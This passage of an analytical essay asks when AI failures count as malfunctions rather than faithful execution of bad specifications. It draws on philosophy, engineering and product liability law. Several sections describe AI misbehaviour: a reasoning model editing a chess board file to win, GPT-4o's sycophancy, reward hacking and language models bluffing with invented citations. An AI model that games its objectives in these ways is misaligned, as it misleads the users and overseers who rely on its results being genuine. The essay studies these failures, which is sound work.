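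This allowance for whole programs seems to undermine their claim about dysfunction. To make the comparison, they treat the program as one token of a broader type, the word processor. But a word processor that loses documents more often than its rivals is less reliable than one expects a word processor to be, which fits their definition of dysfunction. They come close to accepting this for cameras when they write that if every camera of one model failed to take pictures, one could call that model dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. They don't explain why the same couldn't be true of software.

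Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, extends the argument to hardware. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If its voltage sensitivity shifts, it may start to output 1 when either input is 1, which makes it an OR gate. Dewhurst accepts that the component has malfunctioned physically but denies that it computes wrongly, because it now computes OR correctly. By this standard, nothing that computes can compute wrongly, so the standard is useless for recording failures. More usefully, he recommends naming the specific problem, because a programming error and a manufacturing defect need different remedies.

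Dewhurst allows one possible exception. If computing means manipulating representations, as some theories hold, then a false representation might count as a miscomputation. This could matter for language models if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that the models' internal states represent the world.

### Miscomputation at each level

Fresco and Primiero, two of the three philosophers, had earlier proposed a broader vocabulary in *Miscomputation* (2013). They classify the ways a computation can go wrong and treat malfunction, in the usual sense, as only one of them. In their scheme, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, conceptual errors are inconsistencies or broken rules, and material errors are failures to meet requirements. Performable errors, which they also call operational malfunctions, occur when hardware fails. They call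 errors in a program's text "slips."

These errors occur at different levels of abstraction, from what people want down to the physical machine. The table gives one error at each level for an imaginary phone app that blocks calls from call centres.

| Level | What it contains | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | What customers want | They want to block every call centre but also to receive calls from their bank's call centre |
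| Specification | The requirements for the app | No requirement covers callers who hide their numbers |
| Algorithm | The procedure for meeting the requirements | The procedure never updates the list of blocked numbers, although the specification requires it |
| Source code | The procedure in a programming language | The code uses a variable before giving it a value |
| Machine code | The translation for the processor | The compiler translates a comparison wrongly |
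| Execution | The running phone | The phone overheats and its processor fails |

Only the overheated phone's failure is an error of functioning in Turing's sense. Floridi and colleagues would attribute all the other errors to somebody's design. They may be right, but an investigator still needs to know which level to repair. If customers want two incompatible things, for example, rewriting the source code would not help them.

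### The reply from software practice

In Floridi and colleagues' view, every software failure comes from either broken hardware or bad design. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, find two false assumptions behind this claim, which they call "complete control" (engineers determine everything a machine does through the program they write) and "self-containedness" (a program is a complete unit).

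Engineers lack complete control because software has become too complex for any technique to reliably find every fault. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, testers can run a program on only some of its possible inputs, and only for a limited time. A design error nobody can find is still a design error, as a defender of the original argument could reply. But Floridi and colleagues also hold the designer solely responsible for such errors, which is much less plausible if no designer could have found them.

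Programs aren't self-contained either, because many people and processes help to create and run them. The EVE Online patch is an example, although Floridi and colleagues use it to support their own view. The patch did its damage because of a file that belonged to the operating system, and an identical copy would presumably have been harmless on a computer without such a file. So two copies of the same program can perform differently on working hardware, which the argument against dysfunction rules out. De Haas and Houkes conclude that performance can vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error.

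ChatGPT's caching bug involved a design error, but more than one party contributed to the leak. The library's developers wrote the flawed code, while OpenAI chose to use it and then made the server change that triggered the flaw, so it isn't obvious who "the designer" is. De Haas (2025) writes in a summary of *Can't software malfunction?* that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why it failed and who could have anticipated it.

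Primiero, who co-wrote the original argument, has since moved somewhat in this direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he and Buda argued in 2024 that the levels of abstraction leave out the users, developers and policymakers who influence what counts as correct. Specifications change as people use software, and some requirements grow out of earlier mistakes. In a 2026 article listed on PhilPeople, De Haas defends a more traditional standard, which bases a program's function on the effect its designer intended. By that standard, every copy of the program that adds instead of multiplying fails.

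For conventional code, de Haas and Houkes have the stronger case. Floridi and colleagues are right that copies of a program don't wear out or vary as starter motors do, so installing a fresh copy won't remove a bug. But their conclusion that software can't dysfunction depends on judging a program against its own code. Engineers who follow Avižienis and colleagues judge it against its intended function, with good reason, since people install software to perform that function.

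### What changes when nobody wrote the behaviour

Programmers write the code that runs a neural network, but that code is mostly general-purpose arithmetic. The same code can produce sound legal advice or nonsense, depending on the weights. When the faulty program returns 7, a programmer can find the plus sign that should have been a multiplication sign, but no such line of code caused GPT-4o's flattery.

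Turing anticipated this way of building machines. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He didn't expect the first child machine to be good, so an experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. The designer chooses how the machine learns but has only indirect control over what it does afterwards.

It is therefore unclear what the "design" of a trained model is. If the design includes the weights, the model can never depart from it, and nobody can use it as a standard because nobody knows what the weights will produce before running them. The design could instead be the training recipe, meaning the data, objective and procedure. But two runs of the same recipe normally produce different models, because developers start from random weights and shuffle the data. One model may invent more citations than the other.

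This variation makes training runs more like starter motors than like copies of a program. A model can turn out less reliable than one could justifiably expect from its recipe. Such a model dysfunctions by Floridi and colleagues' own definition, even though every copy of its weights performs equally well. Justifying the expectation is difficult, because a developer may train its largest model only once and then have only smaller trial runs and earlier models for comparison.

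### Where an AI system can depart from its design

The training code is ordinary software and can have ordinary bugs. Suppose developers want to reward the answers human raters prefer, but a programmer mistakenly puts a minus sign in front of the reward. Training would then make the least popular answers more likely. Even if every later step worked perfectly, the model would be the opposite of what the developers specified. They could find the bug by reading the code or comparing the computed rewards with the ratings. By contrast, OpenAI added GPT-4o's thumbs-up signal on purpose.

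After training, a model's weights are a long list of numbers stored in files. No document lists what each number should be, so in practice the standard is the version the developers tested and approved. A server's copy differs from that version if a storage fault changes some of the numbers or an engineer loads an older file. Engineers can detect either problem by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from the files' contents that will almost certainly differ if the contents do.

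Floridi and colleagues are inclined to blame the hardware when, for example, a scratched CD-ROM corrupts one instruction in a program. Dewhurst would presumably add that a network with corrupted weights computes correctly according to its new weights. Neither point matters much to the user, who isn't getting the model that the developers tested. Developers also often change weights deliberately, rounding them to fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. A rounded copy is faulty only if it falls short of what they approved.

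The serving software loads the weights, adds the system prompt, passes on the user's words and returns the reply. ChatGPT's leak of chat titles happened in this software, not in the weights. A faulty configuration can be harder to recognise. If a server attaches the wrong system prompt or cuts off the beginning of long conversations, users may think the model itself has got worse. Engineers can check whether the problem disappears when they run the same weights with the approved configuration. The objection to self-containedness applies especially well here, because a reply may depend on libraries, settings and services that different organisations control.

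A language model's output also depends on chance. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the serving software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a wrong digit in a case number has a probability of 2%, the software should choose it about once in fifty draws, so choosing it is consistent with the design. A bug that made the software ignore the probabilities would depart from the design, but a single output would seldom reveal it. Floridi and colleagues make a similar point about an anti-aircraft missile, which may work properly and still miss its target.

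Failure rates are more informative. Suppose that a developer's tests show that a model invents 1% of its citations, and that each invention is independent of the others. The chance of at least one invented citation among 100 is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

One invented citation is therefore no sign that anything has changed. The chance of five or more is only about 0.3%, so five would be a good reason to check the weights and the serving configuration.

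### Which uses of "malfunction" survive

The word "malfunction" is easiest to defend when an AI system demonstrably departs from an approved design, as with corrupted weights, a wrong system prompt or a reversed reward. Floridi and colleagues would attribute these faults to hardware or to people, though they wouldn't deny that something had gone wrong. Anyone who defines the AI system as its hardware, code, weights and settings together can say that the system malfunctioned.

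It also makes sense to say that a whole version of a model malfunctions. Floridi and colleagues set three conditions for the misfunction of a type, and the GPT-4o update appears to meet them. Using the update typically produced a side effect, flattery, which gave people a reason not to use it, and a comparable version that flattered less already existed.

Calling the flattery a side effect assumes that frankness isn't part of a chatbot's function. Floridi and colleagues separate an artefact's function from the constraints on how it should perform that function, because the list of things a camera must not do, for example, is endless. The separation works well for cameras, which are plainly for taking pictures, but less well for a chatbot that gives advice, because its function could be to give honest advice. In that case, the flattering version performed its function worse than comparable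 models and would be dysfunctional, if one allows comparisons between types.

Whether a model's invented citations count as a misfunction may depend on what alternatives are available. Floridi and colleagues don't count a petrol car's pollution as a misfunction, since burning petrol unavoidably pollutes. They expect that judgement to change as clean cars become available at a comparable cost. Some language models already invent citations very rarely, so the fault in the models that do it most looks more like a misfunction than an unavoidable side effect.

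The word "malfunction" is hardest to justify when the only evidence is one false output, or when a company uses it to suggest that nobody is responsible. If every copy of a model behaves the same way because of how the company trained it, no part has broken, and the company should explain its training choices. De Haas and Houkes show that responsibility for software may be spread over many people, but that doesn't make it disappear.

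The chess game is a harder case. When o3 altered the game's files to win, its weights may have been intact, the serving software may have worked, and the outputs may have been ordinary samples from the model's probabilities. It did this far too often for rare sampling accidents to explain it. If this was a malfunction, the evidence has to come from what the developers and experimenters wanted the model to do, and whether the objectives they gave it expressed that.

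## Telling a malfunction from faithful execution of a bad specification

Flattery and invented citations raise the same question as the chess game, namely whether the objectives that people gave a system expressed what they wanted. An investigator can handle all these cases by starting with the standard closest to the system and working upwards:

1. Name the specification. It may be the training objective, a written document or somebody's intention. The objective should serve the document, and the document should express the intention. For ordinary code the lowest standard is the approved design, and for a single task it is the prompt.
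2. Ask whether the system departed from that specification. If it did, it malfunctioned by that standard, and the system needs repair.
3. If it didn't, ask whether the specification departed from the one above it. If so, the system faithfully executed a bad specification, and somebody has to rewrite it. Repeat this step up to the intention.
4. Ask whether the behaviour persists when the same conditions recur, and whom it harms.

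Judging a system only by its developers' intentions makes nearly every bad outcome a malfunction, while judging it only by its training objective makes hardly any outcome one. Sometimes a system causes harm while matching both. A company might want people to chat for as many hours as possible and successfully train a chatbot to that end. If the users suffer, the fault lies in the company's intention, and the chatbot has not malfunctioned.

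*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows why an investigator has to name the specification first. It considers three definitions of a working product and finds each one incomplete. The first is that a product works if it is fit for its intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. The second is that it works if it lives up to the vendor's claims, but the vendor may have promised too little to solve the problem. The third is that it works if it meets the expectations of everyone with a stake in it, but then almost any ethical complaint becomes a complaint that the product is broken.

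Raji and colleagues instead sorted 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 by cause. Among engineering failures, they separate bad design (roughly step 3) from bad implementation (roughly step 2). Their example of bad design is a voice-recognition system that ETS, an American testing organisation, used in 2015 to find people who had cheated in English exams in the UK. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began to cancel visas. Nobody had designed the system to protect people from false accusations. Their example of bad implementation is a formula Idaho used to set limits on Medicaid assistance. The state had to discard two-thirds of its records because of errors, and built the formula on the rest. But choosing which data to use is also a design decision, so another investigator could classify the Idaho case as bad design. Investigators would disagree less if they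 first agreed on a document specifying what data the formula needed.

### Two failures at OpenAI

The caching bug is a malfunction at step 2. The library was supposed to return each reply to the request it answered, and OpenAI intended users to see only their own data. The running service departed from both standards, harming the people whose details it showed to strangers. The bug also shows why an investigator has to recreate the conditions of a failure at step 4. The leak occurred only when a request was cancelled at a particular moment, so an engineer who opened ChatGPT once to check would probably have seen nothing unusual.

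The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is hard to classify. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Jeong notes that commentators called the episode a sycophancy problem, an alignment failure, reward hacking or over-optimization, with no shared way to decide between the labels.

Take the training objective first. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's admission that its changes, which included the new reward based on users' ratings, "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept flattery in check. A made-up example shows how a new signal can reverse a preference without any error in the training. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the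 totals are:

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer wins as soon as w exceeds one-third. A model that then learns to flatter has done what the objective rewards.

So GPT-4o probably followed its training objective, but that objective conflicted with the document above it, OpenAI's Model Spec, which contains honesty principles and discourages flattery. By this procedure, the failure counts as faithful execution of a bad specification. That conclusion would be wrong if the actual reward scores were lower for the flattering replies than for frank ones, because then something went wrong in the training itself.

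OpenAI withdrew the update within days of learning its effects, which suggests that it wanted more than to please its users. A critic might argue that pleasing them was its real intention, so the specification matched the intention and the model followed it. The approval process gives this some support. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI told its testers to concentrate on tone and style, gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy, and let the trial users' approval decide the launch. But the withdrawal is better evidence of what the company wanted than a hurried approval. OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which implies that the ratings were a poor measure of what it meant by a good answer.

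The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's explanation to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was a "personality bug". The comparison fits OpenAI's release process, which had a gap that engineers could find and close, better than it fits the model. The behaviour persisted across conversations, and OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a small chance of encouraging a bad decision would have affected many of them.

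### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

In trained systems, a malfunction and the faithful execution of a bad specification look alike from outside but need different repairs. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome (*Specification gaming*, 2020). In one of their examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking.

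*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) describes the other failure, in which the specification is correct but the system learns a different goal. Pursuing that goal produces good results in the training situations and bad ones in new situations, though the system is as skilful as before. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end, jumping over obstacles on the way. Falling into the obstacles would have suggested that the agent had lost an ability, but it could still clear them and was using that ability to pursue the wrong goal.

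To tell the two apart, an investigator can take the bad behaviour and work out what score the training objective gives it.

| Evidence | Specification gaming | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| Score that the training objective gives the bad behaviour | High | Low |
| Where the behaviour appears | During training as well as later | In situations that differ from training |
| What should reduce it | A better objective | More varied training situations |

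The Lego arm earned a high reward for turning the block over, so it was following its objective, which didn't match what its designers intended. The CoinRun agent had the right objective but failed to follow it, and earned nothing for going past the coin. Goal misgeneralization is therefore a malfunction at step 2 of the decision procedure, even though no component broke. It also calls for a different repair. Langosco and colleagues made the failure much rarer by moving the coin in a small share of the training levels, without changing the reward.

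The test is harder to apply to a chatbot, because its reward often comes from a second model, a reward model, that predicts human ratings and can itself go wrong on unfamiliar text. If the reward model gives a high score to an answer that human raters would have disliked, it has misgeneralized and the chatbot has gamed it, so one incident involves both failures. People may also disagree about what belongs in the specification. Someone who counts the training levels as part of it could say that CoinRun's designers never specified whether the agent should seek the coin or the end of the level, and that the agent's behavior was consistent with all the levels it was trained on. If investigators record whether they count the training data as part of the specification, they can at least see why they disagree.

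### The chess game

The original chess experiment appears in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), by Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research. They gave language models access to a computer's command line and told them to win against a powerful chess engine. A script let the models see the board and make moves, but the position was stored in a text file that they could also edit. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that preceded o3, wrote in its reasoning that the task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. It then edited the file to give itself a winning position, and the engine resigned.

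If the specification is the prompt, the model met it, since the task in the prompt was to win and the game was recorded as a win. At step 3, the prompt differs from what a person who asks for a win at chess ordinarily means, so the episode is specification gaming relative to the prompt. The reasoning that o1-preview produced before it acted supports this reading, because it included a distinction between the task as written and a fair game.

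One could reasonably object that the prompt also told models to explore their environment, and that no rule forbade editing files. Palisade's researchers had also built the environment to find out what models would do, so the model hardly went against their intention. But the intention that counts has to be that of the users the experiment stands in for. A business that asks an agent to pass an audit doesn't usually want it to edit the auditor's spreadsheet, and shouldn't have to forbid it explicitly.

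None of this shows what happened in training. If o3 had earned rewards for altering tests to make them pass, then cheating at chess continues a habit that its objective favoured. If only honest solutions had earned rewards, but the model learned to get a success recorded by any means, then the cheating is goal misgeneralization. OpenAI could search its training records for similar acts and check how they scored. Outsiders can establish only that the behaviour persists, as the 88% rate shows, and that it harmed nobody in this case.

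### Looking for a faulty part inside the model

An investigator who could identify the component that caused the behaviour might not need these inferences. Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, explains what evidence of such a cause would have to show. Researchers can often detect that a network encodes a concept, such as the presence of a person, but this doesn't establish what caused a particular accident.

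In Ko's toy example, a simulated robot drives at 1 metre per second towards a person 2 metres away. An internal hazard signal should trigger the brakes, but a suppressor blocks it, and the robot comes within 0.3 metres of the person after 1.7 seconds. When the simulation is rerun with the suppressor switched off, the robot brakes, but another component detects the loss of speed and accelerates again, so the robot still gets too close, at 3.3 seconds. This result could lead an investigator to conclude wrongly that the suppressor was not at fault.

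A better test comes from the philosophical literature on causation. We keep the backup component idle, as it was in the real accident, and switch off the suppressor. The robot then stops in time, so the suppressor was an actual cause. Its degree of responsibility is 1/k, where k is the number of components we have to change or hold fixed to get a different outcome. Here k is 2, so the suppressor's responsibility is one half, and a repair has to deal with both components.

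Ko's example has three parts and a perfect simulator, while a large model has millions of candidate parts. The example still shows how an investigation of o3 could go wrong. Finding an internal signal for "this is cheating" would not explain why the model cheated, just as the robot's active hazard signal doesn't explain why it failed to brake.

### Why a test can reward an invented citation

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who bluff in an exam. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

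Their explanation begins with pretraining. A model that assigns high probabilities to true statements and low ones to false statements can also sort statements into valid and invalid. Producing valid statements is therefore at least as hard as recognising them, and Kalai and colleagues derive an approximate bound:

rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting valid from invalid statements

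Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so nobody can tell a true claim about them from a false one without having seen the fact. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the data is true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier, simpler version of this result and mentioned references to non-existent articles as an example. Legal citations are probably much like birthdays, because the names of the parties don't predict the volume and page where a judgment appears.

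So an invented citation does not depart from the pretraining objective. That objective rewards models whose probabilities match the frequencies in their data, and the bound applies to those models. But errors are not inevitable after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid inventing anything by replying "I don't know" to all other questions.

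Why don't developers train models to do so? Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an admission of ignorance. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

An abstention scores 0, and p is never below 0, so guessing never loses. To change this, Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for errors of t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence a model ought to have before it answers. The expected score becomes:

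p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above 0 only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper's text prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) If a model has 60% confidence in a citation, its expected score for giving it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it does better to abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

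Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a made-up claim. They doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination would help while the main ones reward bluffing. They want the main tests to state the confidence threshold for answering in their instructions, so that models can adjust to it and are not graded by a hidden rule.

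A public test is not itself a training objective, so it affects a model only if developers train towards it or use its scores to choose between versions. That they do so remains an inference. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests a more direct route. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and the reward model learns this preference from them. A plausible fabrication then receives a higher reward during training than admitting ignorance. The paper classes this as reward hacking, a common name for specification gaming of a reward. Both routes lead to step 3 of the procedure, because the model does what scored well and the score departs from what developers say they want.

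### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge by a firm that compares AI models. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which it defines as:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The rate excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% means the model gave a wrong answer to half the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that half its answers were wrong. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%.

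We can use these figures to check how much the scoring rule matters. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions. The test's net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, and Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. The table shows approximate scores for three models under different penalties for wrong answers.

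| Model | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Without a penalty, Claude Opus 5.5 comes first and Gemini 4 Argon last. With a penalty of 9, the order reverses. The last two columns are hypothetical, because a model told about a harsher penalty might abstain more often. But they show that a developer who looks only at the first column has no reason to prefer the model that abstains instead of guessing.

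The differences show that frequent guessing isn't inherent to language models. A developer can also reduce it without the model losing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September, using an older version of the test, that the rate had fallen from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. This doesn't mean that OpenAI chose 51% as a target, since the rate may be a by-product of other decisions. But a developer that sees the figure and releases the model anyway has accepted that amount of guessing.

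It is harder to say whether the model guesses despite an internal signal that it is unsure, or because that signal wrongly indicates that it is sure. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal activity carries information about whether their answers are accurate. They also reproduce results in which GPT-4's confidence was well matched to its accuracy before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers. If it then abstains on the questions it would have got wrong, it could already detect its uncertainty and its training had taught it to guess. If it keeps guessing, it probably can't detect when it is likely to be wrong.

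Such figures also depend heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's own figures for the hallucination rates of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were 4.2% and 12.2%, and that the company changed these figures after publishing them, then restored them. GPT-6 Astra did better on both tests, but the rates on one test could not be predicted from the rates on the other.

The incentives have begun to change. When it launched the first version of its test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued, as Kalai and colleagues had, that unpenalised errors encourage models and the companies that train them to attempt every question. In the latest version of the firm's overall index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight to factual accuracy and 5% to not hallucinating, so the reward for abstaining is modest. The firm's version of a legal test by the company Harvey is stricter and gives no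 credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This is much closer to how a court treats a brief.

### Output that is indifferent to truth

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reject the vocabulary of error altogether. They use "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who wants to hide the truth, a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. They argue that "hallucination" wrongly suggests that a model usually perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, when it produces true and false sentences in the same way, by working out what text is likely to come next. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is intended to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires no such intention, and conclude that ChatGPT's output is at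 least soft bullshit.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that ChatGPT neither malfunctioned nor lied in the American case *Mata v. Avianca*. Lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and when they asked it whether the cases were real, it assured them that they were. Sarma writes that the system "functioned exactly as designed" by producing the text most likely to satisfy its reward model, and blames the lawyers for treating an instrument as a witness.

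Sarma's account is right about the reward and about the lawyers' duty to check, but it goes only as far as step 2, and it depends on what "as designed" means. A design includes what people built the system to achieve as well as the quantity that training maximised. If OpenAI wanted accurate answers and rewarded convincing ones, then the system worked as trained, but the design of the training failed.

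The guessing rates are some evidence against the claim that models are indifferent to truth. Gemini 4 Argon gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, and for most of the rest it stops short of a full answer. Its output must depend on something that separates what it knows from what it doesn't. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that a model can track its own reliability without caring about truth, as a smoke detector tracks smoke without caring about fires. Sarma anticipates the objection and replies similarly that a system that holds back when its confidence is low is still optimising and has not recognised that unsupported assertions are forbidden. Both replies may be correct about the model's inner nature, but somebody deciding whether to log a failure still needs to distinguish a model that reliably abstains from one that reliably bluffs.

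Whether an invented citation counts as a malfunction therefore depends on what training rewarded, as it would under the selected-effects theory of function. If training rewarded confident answers, the model faithfully executed a bad specification. If training rewarded abstention, the model departed from its objective, and the investigator should look for a malfunction. In both cases, the investigator needs a failure rate for step 4, not a single example.

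### When the written document is unclear

Written specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, seem like the most convenient standard because anyone can read them, but both documents contain broad principles that somebody has to interpret. For example, honesty and kindness can conflict when a nervous beginner asks what is wrong with a poem.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI more than 300,000 requests, each of which forced a choice between two legitimate values. The models behaved very differently from one another on more than 70,000 of them. The researchers reasoned that models trained on a clear document should behave alike, so disagreement should reveal where the document is unclear. They tested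 this on five OpenAI models that are all supposed to follow the Model Spec. Requests on which all five broke the specification were 5 to 13 times as common among those where the models disagreed most. The researchers traced many of the disputed requests to principles that contradict each other or to situations the document doesn't cover. The models they used as judges also sometimes interpreted the same passage differently.

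"Violation" then has several meanings. If a principle is clear and nothing competes with it, a response that breaks it is a departure at step 2. If two principles conflict and the document doesn't rank them, every possible response violates one of them, and blaming the model for its choice would be unfair. If the document doesn't cover the case, no response can violate it, however bad. The last two cases belong at step 3, because the document is what needs repair. If an investigator records all of them as violations by the model, a careful model with a vague document will look worse than a careless model with no document.

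This difficulty doesn't affect the GPT-4o case, because the Model Spec addressed flattery directly. The chess game is less clear. A general instruction to respect what users mean seems to forbid editing the board, but a reader who thinks the user only cared about winning could disagree.

### Manufacturing defects and design defects

Courts have long had to distinguish between products that depart from their design and products whose design is bad. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of US law, says that a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a design defect if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. For example, a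 cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect, but if every bottle of that model breaks too easily, the design is defective.

The distinction closely follows steps 2 and 3. Corrupted weights on one server would be a manufacturing defect. GPT-4o's flattery resembles a design defect, because every copy had it and a less flattering version already existed. Goal misgeneralization fits neither category well. Training produced a different goal from the one the developers intended, which sounds like a departure from the design, but every copy of the model has the fault.

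American courts have been slow to apply either idea to software. Raji and colleagues reported in 2022 that defective software had never led to a products liability verdict, partly because courts doubted that software was a product and partly because most of the losses were financial. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. Claimants who can't identify a particular flaw may be able to use the malfunction doctrine, under which courts accept circumstantial evidence of a defect when a product "fails to perform its manifestly intended function". This could help someone injured by a neural network whose faulty part nobody can find, as long as the network's intended function is clear.

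The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, removes any doubt that software is a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It includes AI systems but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This single test applies to all defects, so a claimant doesn't have to show whether the fault arose in manufacture or design. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, and a maker remains liable for defects that its own later updates introduce.

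Courts must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes. An invented citation fits this rule poorly, because it misleads people by looking normal. A product is also not defective merely because a better one exists, so Gemini 4 Argon's low rate of guessing would not by itself make a rival chatbot defective.

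The four cases predate the new rules, but similar ones could soon arise under them. Someone who suffered a medically recognised psychological injury after a chatbot encouraged their delusions could bring a claim. A lawyer fined for citing fictional cases could not, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. A leak of chat titles would not be enough either, because an invasion of privacy alone doesn't trigger liability. Data protection law may offer another remedy for the leak. Nobody could bring a claim over the chess game, because it caused no damage.

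## Classifying by category, the DSM and the AI manuals modelled on it

Classifying by category means writing a list of types and matching each case to one of them. American psychiatrists have classified mental disorders this way with the DSM since 1952, and several people who classify AI failures have copied its format.

### The parts of a diagnosis

The entry for major depression shows how a DSM category works. It lists nine symptoms: depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a change in appetite or weight, disturbed sleep, visible agitation or slowness, tiredness, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating, and thoughts of death or suicide. A patient needs at least five of them during the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must cause significant distress or interfere with work, relationships or some other part of life. The psychiatrist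 must also rule out other explanations, such as a drug, a thyroid disease, or bipolar disorder, which a past episode of mania would suggest.

A DSM category consists of a list of symptoms, a minimum number of them, a minimum duration, a requirement of impairment and some exclusions. The duration requirement rules out people whose symptoms last only a few days, and the impairment requirement rules out people who have the symptoms but manage well.

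Exclusions matter when different conditions look alike. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, cite 42 patients whom a doctor named Connell described in 1958. Their amphetamine psychosis could not be distinguished from paranoid schizophrenia by its symptoms. Clinicians using psychiatric manuals tell such a drug-induced condition from an independent disorder partly by whether it continues after the drug and its withdrawal effects have worn off.

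A hypothetical entry of this kind for GPT-4o's flattery might require at least three of five behaviours: praising weak work, giving up a correct answer under pressure, endorsing rash plans, agreeing with both sides of a dispute, and withholding criticism that the user asked for. These behaviours would have to appear in most test conversations over a week and make the advice worse. The entry would exclude chatbots whose system prompt included an instruction to flatter.

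### Why the third edition adopted checklists

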